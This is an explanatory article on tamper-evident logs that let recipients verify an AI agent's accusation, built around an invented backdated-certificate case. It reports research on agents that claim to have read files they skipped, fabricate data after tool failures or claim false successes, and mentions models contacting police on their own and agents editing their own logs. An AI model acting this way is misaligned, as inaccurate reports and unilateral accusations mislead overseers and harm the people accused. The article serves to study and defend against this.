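# Tamper-evident agent logs and what they let the recipient of an AI's report check

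## An AI agent's accusation and the records behind it

A tamper-evident agent log records what an AI agent received and did, and is built so that a reader can detect later changes to it. An agent here is a language model run in a loop in which it can call software tools, read the results and act on them. For example, it can search a mailbox, open a file, load a web page or send a message. These logs are particularly useful when an agent accuses someone of wrongdoing, because without one the reader has nothing to check the accusation against.

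Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed that its models tried to contact the police, or took other action, when asked to do something that might be illegal. A commentary from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, points out that any model that can send an email or make a phone call could do the same. It also warns of false positives that would harm real people, and deployed agents have already sent false accusations.

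A *report* is a message in which an agent alleges wrongdoing to someone other than the accused. The *recipient* is whoever receives the report and must decide what to do, such as a compliance office, a regulator, the police or a journalist. The *user* is the person the agent works for, and usually the person accused. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent, and may also be the user.

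Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose rules for disclosures by machines. Each disclosure has separate fields for the agent's own account and for the evidence, such as logs or sensor records, and it is protected only if, among other conditions, reliable items of evidence do not contradict the account. They reserve the word "whistleblowing" for disclosures about the company that makes or deploys the agent, and treat a disclosure about the user as a question of when an agent may break confidentiality. Separating the account from the evidence is useful in both situations, but the recipient usually has only the account.

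### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, follows. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly through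 hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final message.

The *transcript* is the ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Each *tool-call record* in it lists the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. The harness usually writes both.

Even a full transcript can differ from the text the model was given at a particular moment. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted list of items. An agent writing a report at the end of a long job may therefore be working from a condensed version of an email it received in full hours earlier.

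### An invented case: the backdated certificate

The following case is invented. An agent works for the manager of a small building firm, with access to the firm's mail, its shared files and the web. On 2 April it produces a log with eight entries:

1. The manager's request: assemble the safety papers for a finished roofing job.
2. A search of the manager's mailbox for messages about the job.
3. An email of 24 March from the manager's address to a scaffold inspector, asking him to date the safety certificate 3 March.
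4. A call to the shared file store for the certificate.
5. The certificate, a PDF that bears the date 3 March.
6. A call to the web page of a public register of safety certificates.
7. The page returned, which shows no certificate under that number.
8. A report to the safety regulator. It alleges that the manager ordered a backdated certificate, and adds that the agent reviewed the manager's correspondence, the certificate and the register.

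The regulator receives entry 8. The other seven stay in the log, on a computer that the firm or its software supplier controls.

### What the message is worth without the log

In an example from Anthropic, a travel agent built on a language model may finish with a statement that it has booked a flight, but the booking exists only if the reservation database contains it. Entry 8 is likewise only a claim, because the model generated it and can leave things out, invent them or misread them.

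Omissions are common in agents' reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool calls. They gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within the models' reading limits. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have read everything, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the gap. Even when all the evidence for a planted defect had reached the model, the agent failed to mention the defect about one time in six.

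The study used only five jobs, which the researchers designed to demand thorough reading, so the rates will not carry over to every task. But the same type of error could easily occur at the building firm. Suppose the mailbox search returned forty emails and the agent opened three. Its statement that it "reviewed the manager's correspondence" would look the same to the regulator as if it had opened all forty, and a message that explained the date could be among the thirty-seven it didn't open.

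Agents also assert things that no tool returned. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model a user's request for an exact value, such as an account balance, and made it call a tool that always returned unusable data. Under an ordinary deployment prompt, 14.1% of responses either presented a value that the data could not support or declined for an invented reason. The rate was zero when the tool signalled its failure with an error status, but 45.3% when it returned a success status with the value redacted. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is no longer a leading one, though the researchers report the same failure in three others.

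Their count of fabrications includes responses that treat missing data as zero or "none". An agent could easily make that mistake with entry 7, because a register page that loads normally but fails to fetch its results looks much like a page with no matching certificate.

An agent's instructions can make false reports more likely. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed six models a tool call that had plainly failed and collected their replies to the user. Without special instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that had not occurred and 28.3% contained fabricated detail. In the three models tested first, the rate of false success claims reached 85.0% in scenarios that forced a choice between answers and stayed near zero in neutral ones. The scenarios differed in content as well as wording, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pressure to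 choose. Still, the situation of an agent told to mark each job "compliant" or "non-compliant" seems closer to the forced-choice scenarios than to the neutral ones.

Both teams found that a small change in the instructions removed most errors. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that made the model declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, and the error rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, and the false success rate fell to 0.8%. An operator can adopt such measures, but a regulator who holds only the message cannot check what the agent put in the evidence field.

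None of the three experiments asked an agent to accuse anyone, so their percentages are not error rates for accusations. But in all three, the researchers identified the errors by comparing what the agent said with a record of what its tools had done or returned. The regulator would need the same kind of record to check an accusation, and some reason to trust it.

### Hash, signature, key and timestamp

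A *hash* is a fixed-length string that a hash function computes from a file of any length. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. If someone changes one digit of the date in the certificate PDF, its hash will almost certainly change too, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A regulator who has held the hash since April can therefore tell whether a PDF that arrives in June is the same file. This works only if nobody could tamper with the hash in the meantime, because someone who can replace both the file and the hash leaves no mismatch.

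A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a secret number. The signer's software hashes the data and uses the secret number to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public number. The check fails if the data have changed, but it passes even if the signed statement is false. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the specification for US federal agencies, a recipient can also use the signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signer produced it.

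The secret number is the *signing key*, or private key. Only someone who has it can sign, and according to NIST the security of the system depends on keeping it secret. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not who. The recipient also needs separate grounds to believe that the public number belongs to the party named. If the building firm keeps the key for its agent's log on an office server, the manager, or a colleague with a grudge, may be able to rewrite the log and sign it again.

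A *timestamp* is a statement of when something happened or existed. The time in a log entry normally comes from the clock of the computer that writes it, and whoever runs that computer can reset the clock. A stronger timestamp comes from an outside service, which signs the time together with a hash of the data. It shows that the data existed by that time, but not how long before then it was created. An outside timestamp of 2 April on the certificate would show that the PDF existed by then. To prove backdating, the regulator would have to show that the PDF did *not* exist on 3 March, which the timestamp cannot do.

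Designers combine these parts differently for different purposes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions in the life of a model, including training data, approvals and deployments. The regulator could learn from such a trail which version of the model was running on 2 April, under which settings, and who had approved it, but would need the agent's own log for the eight entries.

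### The recipient's six questions

Suppose the regulator now obtains the whole log. The regulator would still have to answer six questions to get from those eight entries to a finding against the manager, and the inference can fail at each one for a different reason.

| Question | How the answer could be "no" in the building firm's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the log unaltered? | Someone edited the date in entry 3 after the run. |
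| 2. Is it complete? | The agent also opened an email in which the inspector explained the date, and the log has no entry for it. |
| 3. Did the agent receive these inputs? | The harness logged the register page in full but passed the model only a fragment. |
| 4. Who made them? (Was it the person named?) | A colleague wrote the email from the manager's account. |
| 5. Are they true? | The register was out of date and the certificate was in order. |
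| 6. Do they show wrongdoing by this person? | The inspector examined the scaffold on 3 March, forgot the paperwork, and the manager asked him to put the right date on it. |

The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. Knowing who wrote entry 3 is of little use if its text may have changed since. A "no" does not clear the manager, because a true accusation can come with a damaged log. The regulator would then have to establish the facts by other means.

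Cryptography deals best with the first question. If the harness signed the entries as it wrote them, and a party outside the firm has held a hash of the log since 2 April, the regulator can detect a later edit. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend the method to long logs that grow over time.

Tamper-evident logs can only partly show whether anything is missing. Hashes and signatures can expose the removal of an entry after signing, but they cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded, because no hash or signature of it exists.

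The third question concerns the harness. Its signature on entry 7 shows that the harness, or someone else with its key, signed the entry, but it is not independent evidence of the text the model received. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or a service about which software ran or what it observed, can provide some of that evidence.

The answer to the fourth question depends largely on the source. If the sender's mail server signed the email, or the inspector signed the PDF, the regulator can trace the item to a server or a key. Identifying the person behind it requires other evidence, such as who knew the manager's password.

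Signatures can't answer the fifth or sixth question. Someone could have planted the email and the PDF where the agent would find them, to make the manager look guilty, and the log would still pass every check. Even if both are genuine, the regulator still has to find out when the inspector visited the site and what the rules allow when a certificate goes out late.

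## What a tamper-evident log proves

The harness writes the building firm's log one entry at a time, so it needs a fingerprint that it can extend as the log grows. The simplest method is a *hash chain*, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a string of zeros. The first hash, h₁, therefore depends only on entry 1, while h₈ depends on all eight entries and their order.

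Suppose the regulator has held h₈ since 2 April, and in May someone changes the date on the certificate in entry 5. When the regulator recomputes the chain from the altered log, h₁ to h₄ are unchanged, but h₅ is different. So are h₆, h₇ and h₈, because each is computed partly from the hash before it. The regulator can therefore detect the edit just by comparing the new h₈ with the one it holds. If whoever made the change left the old hashes beside the entries, the first mismatch also shows which entry was edited.

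Removing entry 5 has a similar effect. The harness computed h₆ from h₅, but the regulator now has to compute it from h₄ and gets a different value. Reordering also breaks the chain. If someone moved the report ahead of the register search, to make it look as if the agent accused the manager before checking, every hash from the sixth position on would change.

Harmless changes can break the chain too. If a database export lists the fields of an entry in a different order, the hash changes although the information is the same. Designers therefore fix one exact way to write each entry as bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, uses a binary format with a fixed field order for this reason.

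### Checkpoints and the holder of the signing key

The hash function is public, so someone who edits entry 5 can also recompute h₅ to h₈ and store the new values. If h₈ is signed, they also need the signing key to hide the change. A manager with access to that key can edit entry 3 to remove the request for an earlier date, recompute h₃ to h₈ and sign the new h₈. The rewritten log then passes every check.

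A party outside the log keeper's control can make such a rewrite detectable by holding a *checkpoint*, a signed summary of the log at one moment. The example in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for public logs, contains the log's name, the number of entries, a hash and signatures. If the outside party has held a checkpoint since 2 April, the regulator can compare it with the log the firm hands over in June. A mismatch shows that someone with the key signed two different histories.

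The number of entries matters because a hash chain alone does not expose deletions at the end. Entries 1 to 5 and h₅ form a valid chain, so a regulator who received only those five entries could not tell that later ones were missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting such a deletion requires someone who holds a later entry. A checkpoint for eight entries can be used instead.

The accusation could include a checkpoint. If the harness adds h₇ to the report in entry 8 before sending it, the regulator receives a fingerprint of the first seven entries with the accusation. The firm could still refuse to hand over its log, but it could not hand over a different version of those entries undetected.

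A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers, and only once it has left the firm. Anyone who rewrites the log before then leaves no trace, so the interval between checkpoints matters. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the harness groups log entries into batches and stores one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each hash also covers the one before it, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. With 100 entries per batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues put the blockchain fees at $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The building firm's run has only eight entries, which would stay in an unfinished batch unless the harness closed it early.

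Timing also matters in *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026), a draft proposal for recording agent runs. At the end of a run, the harness hashes each file of the record, such as the list of tool calls, then hashes the list of those hashes into a single value. G calls this value the "witness root", although no outside witness takes part in computing it. Because an operator could edit the files and compute a new root, the draft recommends registering the root with an outside service, whose receipt shows the time of registration. Edits made before registration would still go unnoticed.

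### Forward integrity: erasing old keys

A harness may go for hours without sending a checkpoint, for example because it has lost its network connection. With *forward integrity*, someone who breaks into the computer during that time and obtains the current key still can't forge entries from before the break-in. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) gives the underlying constructions and applies them to access logs. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) similarly aims to stop an intruder from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them undetected.

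They describe the mechanism in an earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. It uses a *message authentication code*, a short tag that a computer calculates from data and a secret key. Unlike a signature, a tag can only be checked by someone who has the same secret key, and that person could also have made it. On the eight-entry log, a simplified version works as follows:

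1. Before the run, the harness and a trusted outside machine agree on a secret key, K₁.
2. The harness writes entry 1, computes h₁ and uses K₁ to make a tag for it.
3. It hashes K₁ to obtain the next key, K₂, and erases K₁.
4. It repeats the procedure for each later entry.

The outside machine still has K₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in after entry 6 finds only K₇. Hash functions can't be reversed, so the intruder cannot use K₇ to recover K₅ and make a valid tag for an altered entry 5.

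However, the intruder can write anything from entry 7 on. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control. They also assume that the logging machine behaves correctly until then, which is a poor assumption when the operator is the one accused. If the building firm installed the harness, the manager could have kept a copy of K₁ from the start. The scheme would then not protect the log against the manager, though it would still protect it against a burglar in May.

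#### Deleting the end of the log

Forward integrity also does not stop an intruder from deleting the most recent entries, which is called a *truncation attack*. Suppose the intruder breaks in after entry 8 and deletes entries 6 to 8, which record the register search and the report. Entries 1 to 5 still have valid tags. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the outside machine will not detect the deletion unless it has a record of how long the log should be.

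In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the harness writes a closing entry and then erases the last key. An intruder can't move the closing entry to an earlier position, because the key for that position no longer exists. But if a log has no closing entry, the regulator can't tell a deletion from a crash or an agent that is still working.

Ma and Tsudik also found a weakness in how a third party checks the log. In the original design, an auditor goes through the hash chain and asks the outside machine to verify only the last tag, because the last hash covers everything before it. An intruder who arrives after entry 6 can alter entry 5, recompute h₅ and h₆, and use K₇ and K₈ to make valid tags for entries 7 and 8. The last tag then passes, although the tags for entries 5 and 6 no longer match. The regulator would therefore have to get every tag checked.

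One remedy for truncation is to combine the signatures on all entries into one and erase the individual signatures. An intruder cannot extract one entry's signature from the combined signature, so it won't verify a shortened log. The intruder must either keep every entry or start a new log. The harness must also erase earlier combined signatures, because a backup made after entry 5 would contain a valid signature for a five-entry log.

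Tamper-evident logging schemes need careful review even when they come with a mathematical proof of security. Gutmann (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, cites a paper that broke three secure logging schemes, all of which had such proofs.

For most agents, frequent checkpoints seem to be the better protection. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines without a reliable, permanent connection, and say that a machine with one could just send out each entry as it writes it. An agent that uses a model on a remote server already needs a connection at almost every step, so its harness could send a 32-byte hash to an outside party each time it queries the model.

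### Merkle trees and proofs for a single entry

To check entry 5 against h₈, the regulator needs every entry or hash that the chain takes in after it, and a way to confirm what came before. For eight entries that is easy, but an agent may produce thousands, many of them full of private mail that has nothing to do with the accusation. A *Merkle tree* lets the regulator check one entry with only a few hashes. The harness hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, remains:

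```
                    root
                 /        \
            N1-4            N5-8
           /    \          /    \
        N1-2    N3-4    N5-6    N7-8
        /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
       L1  L2  L3  L4  L5  L6  L7  L8
```

L5 is the hash of entry 5, N5-6 is the hash of L5 and L6 joined together, and so on. Changing entry 5 changes L5, N5-6, N5-8 and the root, so a checkpoint only needs to contain the root and the number of entries.

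An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry belongs to the tree with a given root. For entry 5, the firm gives the regulator the entry and three hashes: L6, N7-8 and N1-4. The regulator then does the following:

1. Hash entry 5 to get L5.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get N5-6.
3. Hash N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8.
4. Hash N1-4 with N5-8 to get the root, and compare it with the root in the checkpoint.

If the roots match, the log contains entry 5 in exactly that form and at that position, because altering the certificate would change the root.

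The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of eight entries needs three hashes (2³ = 8), and a log of a million needs about 20 (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) measured proof sizes on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB with their tree and roughly 800 MB with a hash chain.

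*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies almost the same tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It adds one safeguard: before hashing, the harness (in that paper, the log server) puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could present the joined hashes L5 and L6 as a log entry, because that entry would hash to N5-6, just as the pair does.

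#### What the other entries reveal or leave out

The three hashes do not reveal the text of the other entries, but the regulator could use them to confirm a guess. Entry 6 is a call to a public register's web page, and a regulator who guessed the entry's exact wording could hash the guess and compare it with L6. The harness can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key, so an operator can open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed.

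Selective disclosure can mislead as well as protect privacy. The inclusion proof for entry 3, the manager's email, would still be valid if another entry contained the inspector's explanation of the date, and a regulator who saw only entry 3 would not know about that explanation.

Crosby and Wallach offer a partial solution called *Merkle aggregation*. The party that submits an entry can attach a flag to it, such as "email". Each node in the tree carries the flag if any entry below it does, and the hashes include the flags. When the regulator asks for all emails in the log, the firm must open every branch that has the flag and can withhold only branches whose top node lacks it. The regulator can then verify that the list is complete without reading anything else. This check depends on the harness flagging each entry correctly, and it cannot cover an email that the harness never logged.

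#### Consistency between two checkpoints

An inclusion proof applies to only one checkpoint, and a log keeper could rewrite old entries before issuing the next checkpoint. A *consistency proof* shows that the later log contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones only at the end.

Suppose the harness sent out one checkpoint after entry 6 and another after entry 8. The root after six entries was the hash of N1-4 and N5-6, because entries 7 and 8 did not exist yet. The firm gives the regulator three hashes: N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The regulator computes the old root from N1-4 and N5-6. It then combines N5-6 and N7-8 to get N5-8, and combines N1-4 and N5-8 to get the new root. If both roots match the checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

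The regulator can do this check without seeing any entries. According to Laurie and colleagues, it needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, which is 21 hashes for a million entries. Crosby and Wallach explain that with a plain hash chain, the regulator would need every entry between the two checkpoints.

A tamper-evident log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log keeper who knows nobody will ever examine a checkpoint can alter the entries under it without being caught. Random checks are enough to catch a log keeper who tampers regularly, but they could miss a single edit to one accusation. A regulator who receives an accusation should therefore check the log behind it and not rely on general audits of the operator.

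### Different logs for different people

A dishonest log keeper can keep two versions of a log instead of altering one. The firm could give the regulator a version that includes the inspector's email explaining the date, and give its insurer a version without that email. Each version would have its own root, a valid signature and valid inclusion proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around their auditing methods by showing different views to different clients. They leave the solution outside their specification and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

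The regulator and the insurer could discover the deception by comparing checkpoints. No consistency proof can connect the two versions, and the firm's signature is on both. *tlog checkpoint*, a companion specification to *tlog cosignature*, forbids a log from signing two such checkpoints, so the pair would be evidence of misconduct. But the regulator and the insurer may not know of each other. Crosby and Wallach suggest that participants share checkpoints with each other, or that the log keeper publish each one publicly.

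*Witnesses*, outside parties that countersign checkpoints, make the comparison routine. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces the idea to a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues. Under *tlog witness*, the specification for such a service, the log sends each new checkpoint to the witness with a consistency proof. The witness checks it against the last checkpoint it recorded for that log and, if the two are consistent, returns a timestamped countersignature. The witness only has to store one checkpoint per log and doesn't need to see the manager's email.

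If a witness has countersigned the regulator's version, it will refuse to countersign the insurer's version, because no valid consistency proof exists between the two. The firm could ask a different witness to countersign the second version. Recipients can prevent this by requiring countersignatures from a majority of the witnesses. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, two conflicting versions would need six countersignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do.

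A countersignature doesn't show that the entries are true. The first one also shows little about the log's history, since the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one. And because witnesses track each log by its name and key, the firm could run a second log under another name and have both countersigned. The regulator therefore needs to know in advance which log belongs to the agent. For instance, the operator could register the log before putting the agent to work.

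Operators can also act as witnesses for each other. In a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, two logging machines exchange their latest hashes, and each records the other's in its own log. The building firm would then have to get the other company to rewrite its log too in order to change an old entry undetected. If that company has exchanged hashes with others, they might also have to rewrite their logs.

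A public blockchain solves the same problem by letting everyone read the same sequence of checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is worth the cost mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral intermediary. If they have, a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A regulator that expects reports from agents could publish a list of witnesses it accepts, which would make a blockchain unnecessary in most cases.

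### Timestamps, backdating and stolen keys

A witness's countersignature includes a time, so it also works as a timestamp for the log. An outside timestamping service does the same for a single file. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for these services, the requester sends only a hash, so the service never receives the file.

The recipient must trust the service's clock and its signing key. A dishonest service, or a thief with its key, could sign a hash today and give it last month's date. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the timestamps in a hash chain, so that nobody could insert a backdated one without changing all the later ones. Crosby and Wallach adapt their tree to this purpose. The service collects hashes in rounds and publishes each round's root in a medium such as a newspaper. A file's owner can later prove that the service received the file's hash between two published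 roots, even if the service has closed or refuses to help.

A timestamp of 2 April doesn't prove that the scaffold certificate was backdated, since the file may be older than its timestamp. A timestamp of 3 March would help the manager a great deal, because it would show that this exact PDF existed on the date written on it. Not having that earlier timestamp proves nothing, since few inspectors would think to request one.

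The harness can show that a log was not made before a certain date by including something that nobody could have known earlier. Suppose entry 1 contains a random number that a witness published on the morning of 2 April, and the witness countersigned the finished log that evening. The harness must have computed all eight hashes during that day, though the documents in the log could be older.

Outside times are also the best defence when someone steals a signing key. Suppose a thief obtains the harness's key on 10 April, writes a false log and dates every entry 2 April. The signature is valid, and the entries appear to predate the theft. Figuera addresses this attack in a protocol where outside services sign receipts for an agent's actions and publish them in a public log. The recipient uses the time the public log accepted the receipt, not the time the signer wrote in it. A receipt dated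 2 April that reached the log on 12 April would count as signed after the theft, so the recipient would reject it.

Under this rule, a genuine signature also loses its value if nobody registered it before the theft. The rule also requires someone to know when the theft happened. A firm that notices on 20 April that its key is missing may not know whether the thief has had it for a day or a month.

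The rule also helps against false claims of theft. A manager who wants to disown a genuine log could claim that someone stole the key and used it. If three witnesses countersigned the log on 2 April, the manager would have to argue that the thief had the key by then. Any sign that the firm was still using the key without concern would count against that claim.

### Guarantees, assumptions and attacks

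| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Attack that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | An edit, removal or reordering changes the last hash. | The recipient has the genuine last hash. | Someone edits an entry, recomputes the later hashes and replaces the last one. |
| Signature on the last hash | Someone with the key approved this version. | The key is secret and its holder is honest. | The key's holder rewrites the log and signs it again. |
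| Outside checkpoint | The entries it covers have not changed since it left the firm. | The party that keeps it is independent of the operator. | The operator rewrites entries before sending the checkpoint. |
| Forward integrity | An intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in. | The harness was honest until then and erased its old keys. | The operator keeps a copy of the first key, or an intruder deletes the end of an unfinished log. |
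| Inclusion proof | This entry is in the log in exactly this form. | The recipient has the genuine root. | The operator discloses one entry and withholds another that explains it. |
| Consistency proof | The later log only adds entries to the earlier one. | Someone compares the two checkpoints. | The operator shows different logs to people who never compare them. |
| Witness countersignatures | Recipients of the same log see the same history. | Enough witnesses are honest, and the recipient knows which log is the right one. | Witnesses collude, or the operator runs a second log under another name. |
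| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by the stated time. | The service's clock is right and its key is secret. | A thief uses the service's key to sign an earlier date. |

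## Who writes the record, and whether it is complete

The building firm's log can pass every check described so far and still lack an event the harness never recorded, such as the agent opening an email in which the inspector explained the date. To find such a gap, the regulator needs an *independent record* of the event, meaning one written by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

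### Four possible writers

The harness has the fullest view of a run, but the operator controls its code and usually its signing key. An agent that can run commands on the same computer may also be able to edit the log.

Some operators send the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate program that every outgoing email or web request must pass through. If the agent can't edit the gateway's log, that log can expose a faulty or hijacked agent. The log doesn't protect against the operator, who also runs the gateway.

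An outside custodian is a company that stores log entries for the operator. It can stop the operator from changing an entry later, but it knows only what the operator sends.

The service that answers the agent's call, by contrast, takes part in the event. At the building firm, the company that hosts the mailbox knows which messages it delivered to the agent, and the operator of the public register knows which page it returned. Each can observe only its own part of the run.

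| Writer | Who could forge an entry | Who could omit an event | Who could withhold entries later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The operator, anyone else with the key, or an agent that can edit the log | The same parties | The operator |
| Operator's gateway | The operator | The operator, or an agent that finds a way around the gateway | The operator |
| Outside custodian | The operator, before sending the entry | The operator, by never sending it | The custodian |
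| Answering service | The service | The service, or an agent that does not call it | The service, or whoever stores its records or can decrypt them |

A gateway may count as independent in a large company, where one team runs the agent and another runs the mail system, but in a small building firm the manager may be in charge of both. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of agent actions and distinguishes several relationships between two signers. They may use the same key, belong to the same administrative unit, have separate roles in one organization, or belong to different organizations. Only the last counts as independent evidence. Different keys don't show that the signers are independent, because one person can hold both.

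### Internet drafts for agent records

In 2026 several people submitted proposals for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire within six months. None is an IETF standard.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) is the proposal closest to the custodian model. It is a draft that expires on 15 October 2026. SCITT is an IETF architecture for logs of signed statements. The IETF published it as a specification in June 2026, but that gives no status to the drafts that build on it. Emirdag works for VERIDIC, the company behind the record format that the draft uses.

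Under this draft, the operator makes one record for each consequential action, such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data:

1. The operator's software captures the action, replaces sensitive fields with hashes and signs the record.
2. It sends the record to the custodian within 300 seconds of capturing it.
3. The custodian checks the signature, the link to the previous record and the sequence number, which must be exactly one higher than the last.
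4. If everything is in order, the custodian adds the record to the chain and returns a signed receipt.

A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a suppressed record only if the record had a number before it disappeared. Emirdag argues that this check would work even if an attacker controlled the capture software, but if the software skips the inspector's email altogether, the next record takes the next number and no gap appears. The draft also acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who work together can invent or suppress records undetected.

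In their draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, so that a reader can compare records from different vendors' agents. An early presentation at an IETF meeting promised cryptographic proof that the recorded behavior was the actual behavior. A signed log can't provide that proof. The slides for a later IETF meeting, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, drop the promise and state that a signature proves who signed a record, not that its contents are true. For the same reason, the format has separate fields for the agent and for the software that recorded it.

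Toraman's draft, which expires in February 2027, is the most explicit about omissions. It requires readers to reject a chain that does not start with its first record. Even if a chain passes every check, readers may not conclude that it is complete, because nothing in the records presented can reveal one that the firm withheld. According to the draft, the reference software does not yet produce records that a SCITT log would have to accept, and nobody has published a reproducible test of registering one with an outside log.

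### Sello: receipts from the service that answers the call

In all three drafts, the signature normally comes from the operator's side. In Sello, a protocol Figuera published in May 2026, it comes from the service that answers the agent's call. The service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts the receipt to the agent's owner and publishes it in a Merkle log. The *owner* is the party that deploys the agent and reads the receipts. Figuera treats the operator as a separate and possibly dishonest party, such as a hosting company, but in a small firm the owner and operator are often the same.

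Before the run, the owner creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The public key goes into an *authorization token*, a signed piece of data that the agent presents whenever it calls a service. To redirect its receipts, an agent would have to change the key in the token, which would invalidate the issuer's signature.

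If the public register in the building firm's case supported Sello, the lookup in entries 6 and 7 would produce a receipt as follows:

1. The harness sends the request to the register together with the token.
2. The register verifies the signature on the token and takes the owner's public key from it.
3. It looks up the certificate number, or refuses the request.
4. It notes the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of its response, the status (success, error or denied) and the time.
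5. It encrypts these details with the owner's public key.
6. It signs the encrypted version with its own signing key.
7. It submits the result to a log named in the token, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

To read the receipts later, the owner hashes the token and queries the log for everything filed under that hash. For each receipt, the owner checks the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have countersigned, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the details.

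Neither the agent nor the operator has the register's signing key, so neither can forge the receipt. If someone at the firm edits entry 7 to remove a certificate from the page, the page will no longer match the hash in the receipt. But the receipt covers only what the register sent, and the harness may have passed less than that to the model.

Receipts are small and quick to create. Each is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request, because it contains hashes rather than the data. In Figuera's benchmark on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and verifying one took about 0.28 milliseconds. Verifying 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of computing time. The benchmark used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times do not include the delay of submitting receipts over a network. A service could avoid making the agent wait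 by answering first and submitting the receipt afterwards.

#### Missing and false receipts

If the agent calls no service, no receipt exists. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation. The same limitation applies to anything the agent does on the firm's own computers. If the inspector's email is in a folder that the harness downloaded earlier, no outside service can issue a receipt when the agent opens it. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services would issue receipts at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent called them, so that missing receipts would be noticeable. But an operator could block those receipts too, and the first version of Sello doesn't include them.

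A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If an action involves several services, all of them would have to take part, which makes the deception harder but not impossible. In the building firm's case, only the register would have a receipt for the lookup, so the regulator would have nothing to compare it with. A service can also sign an old event a second time, so that one lookup appears as two. Sello's rule for removing duplicates catches the copy only if its timestamp matches the original's to the second.

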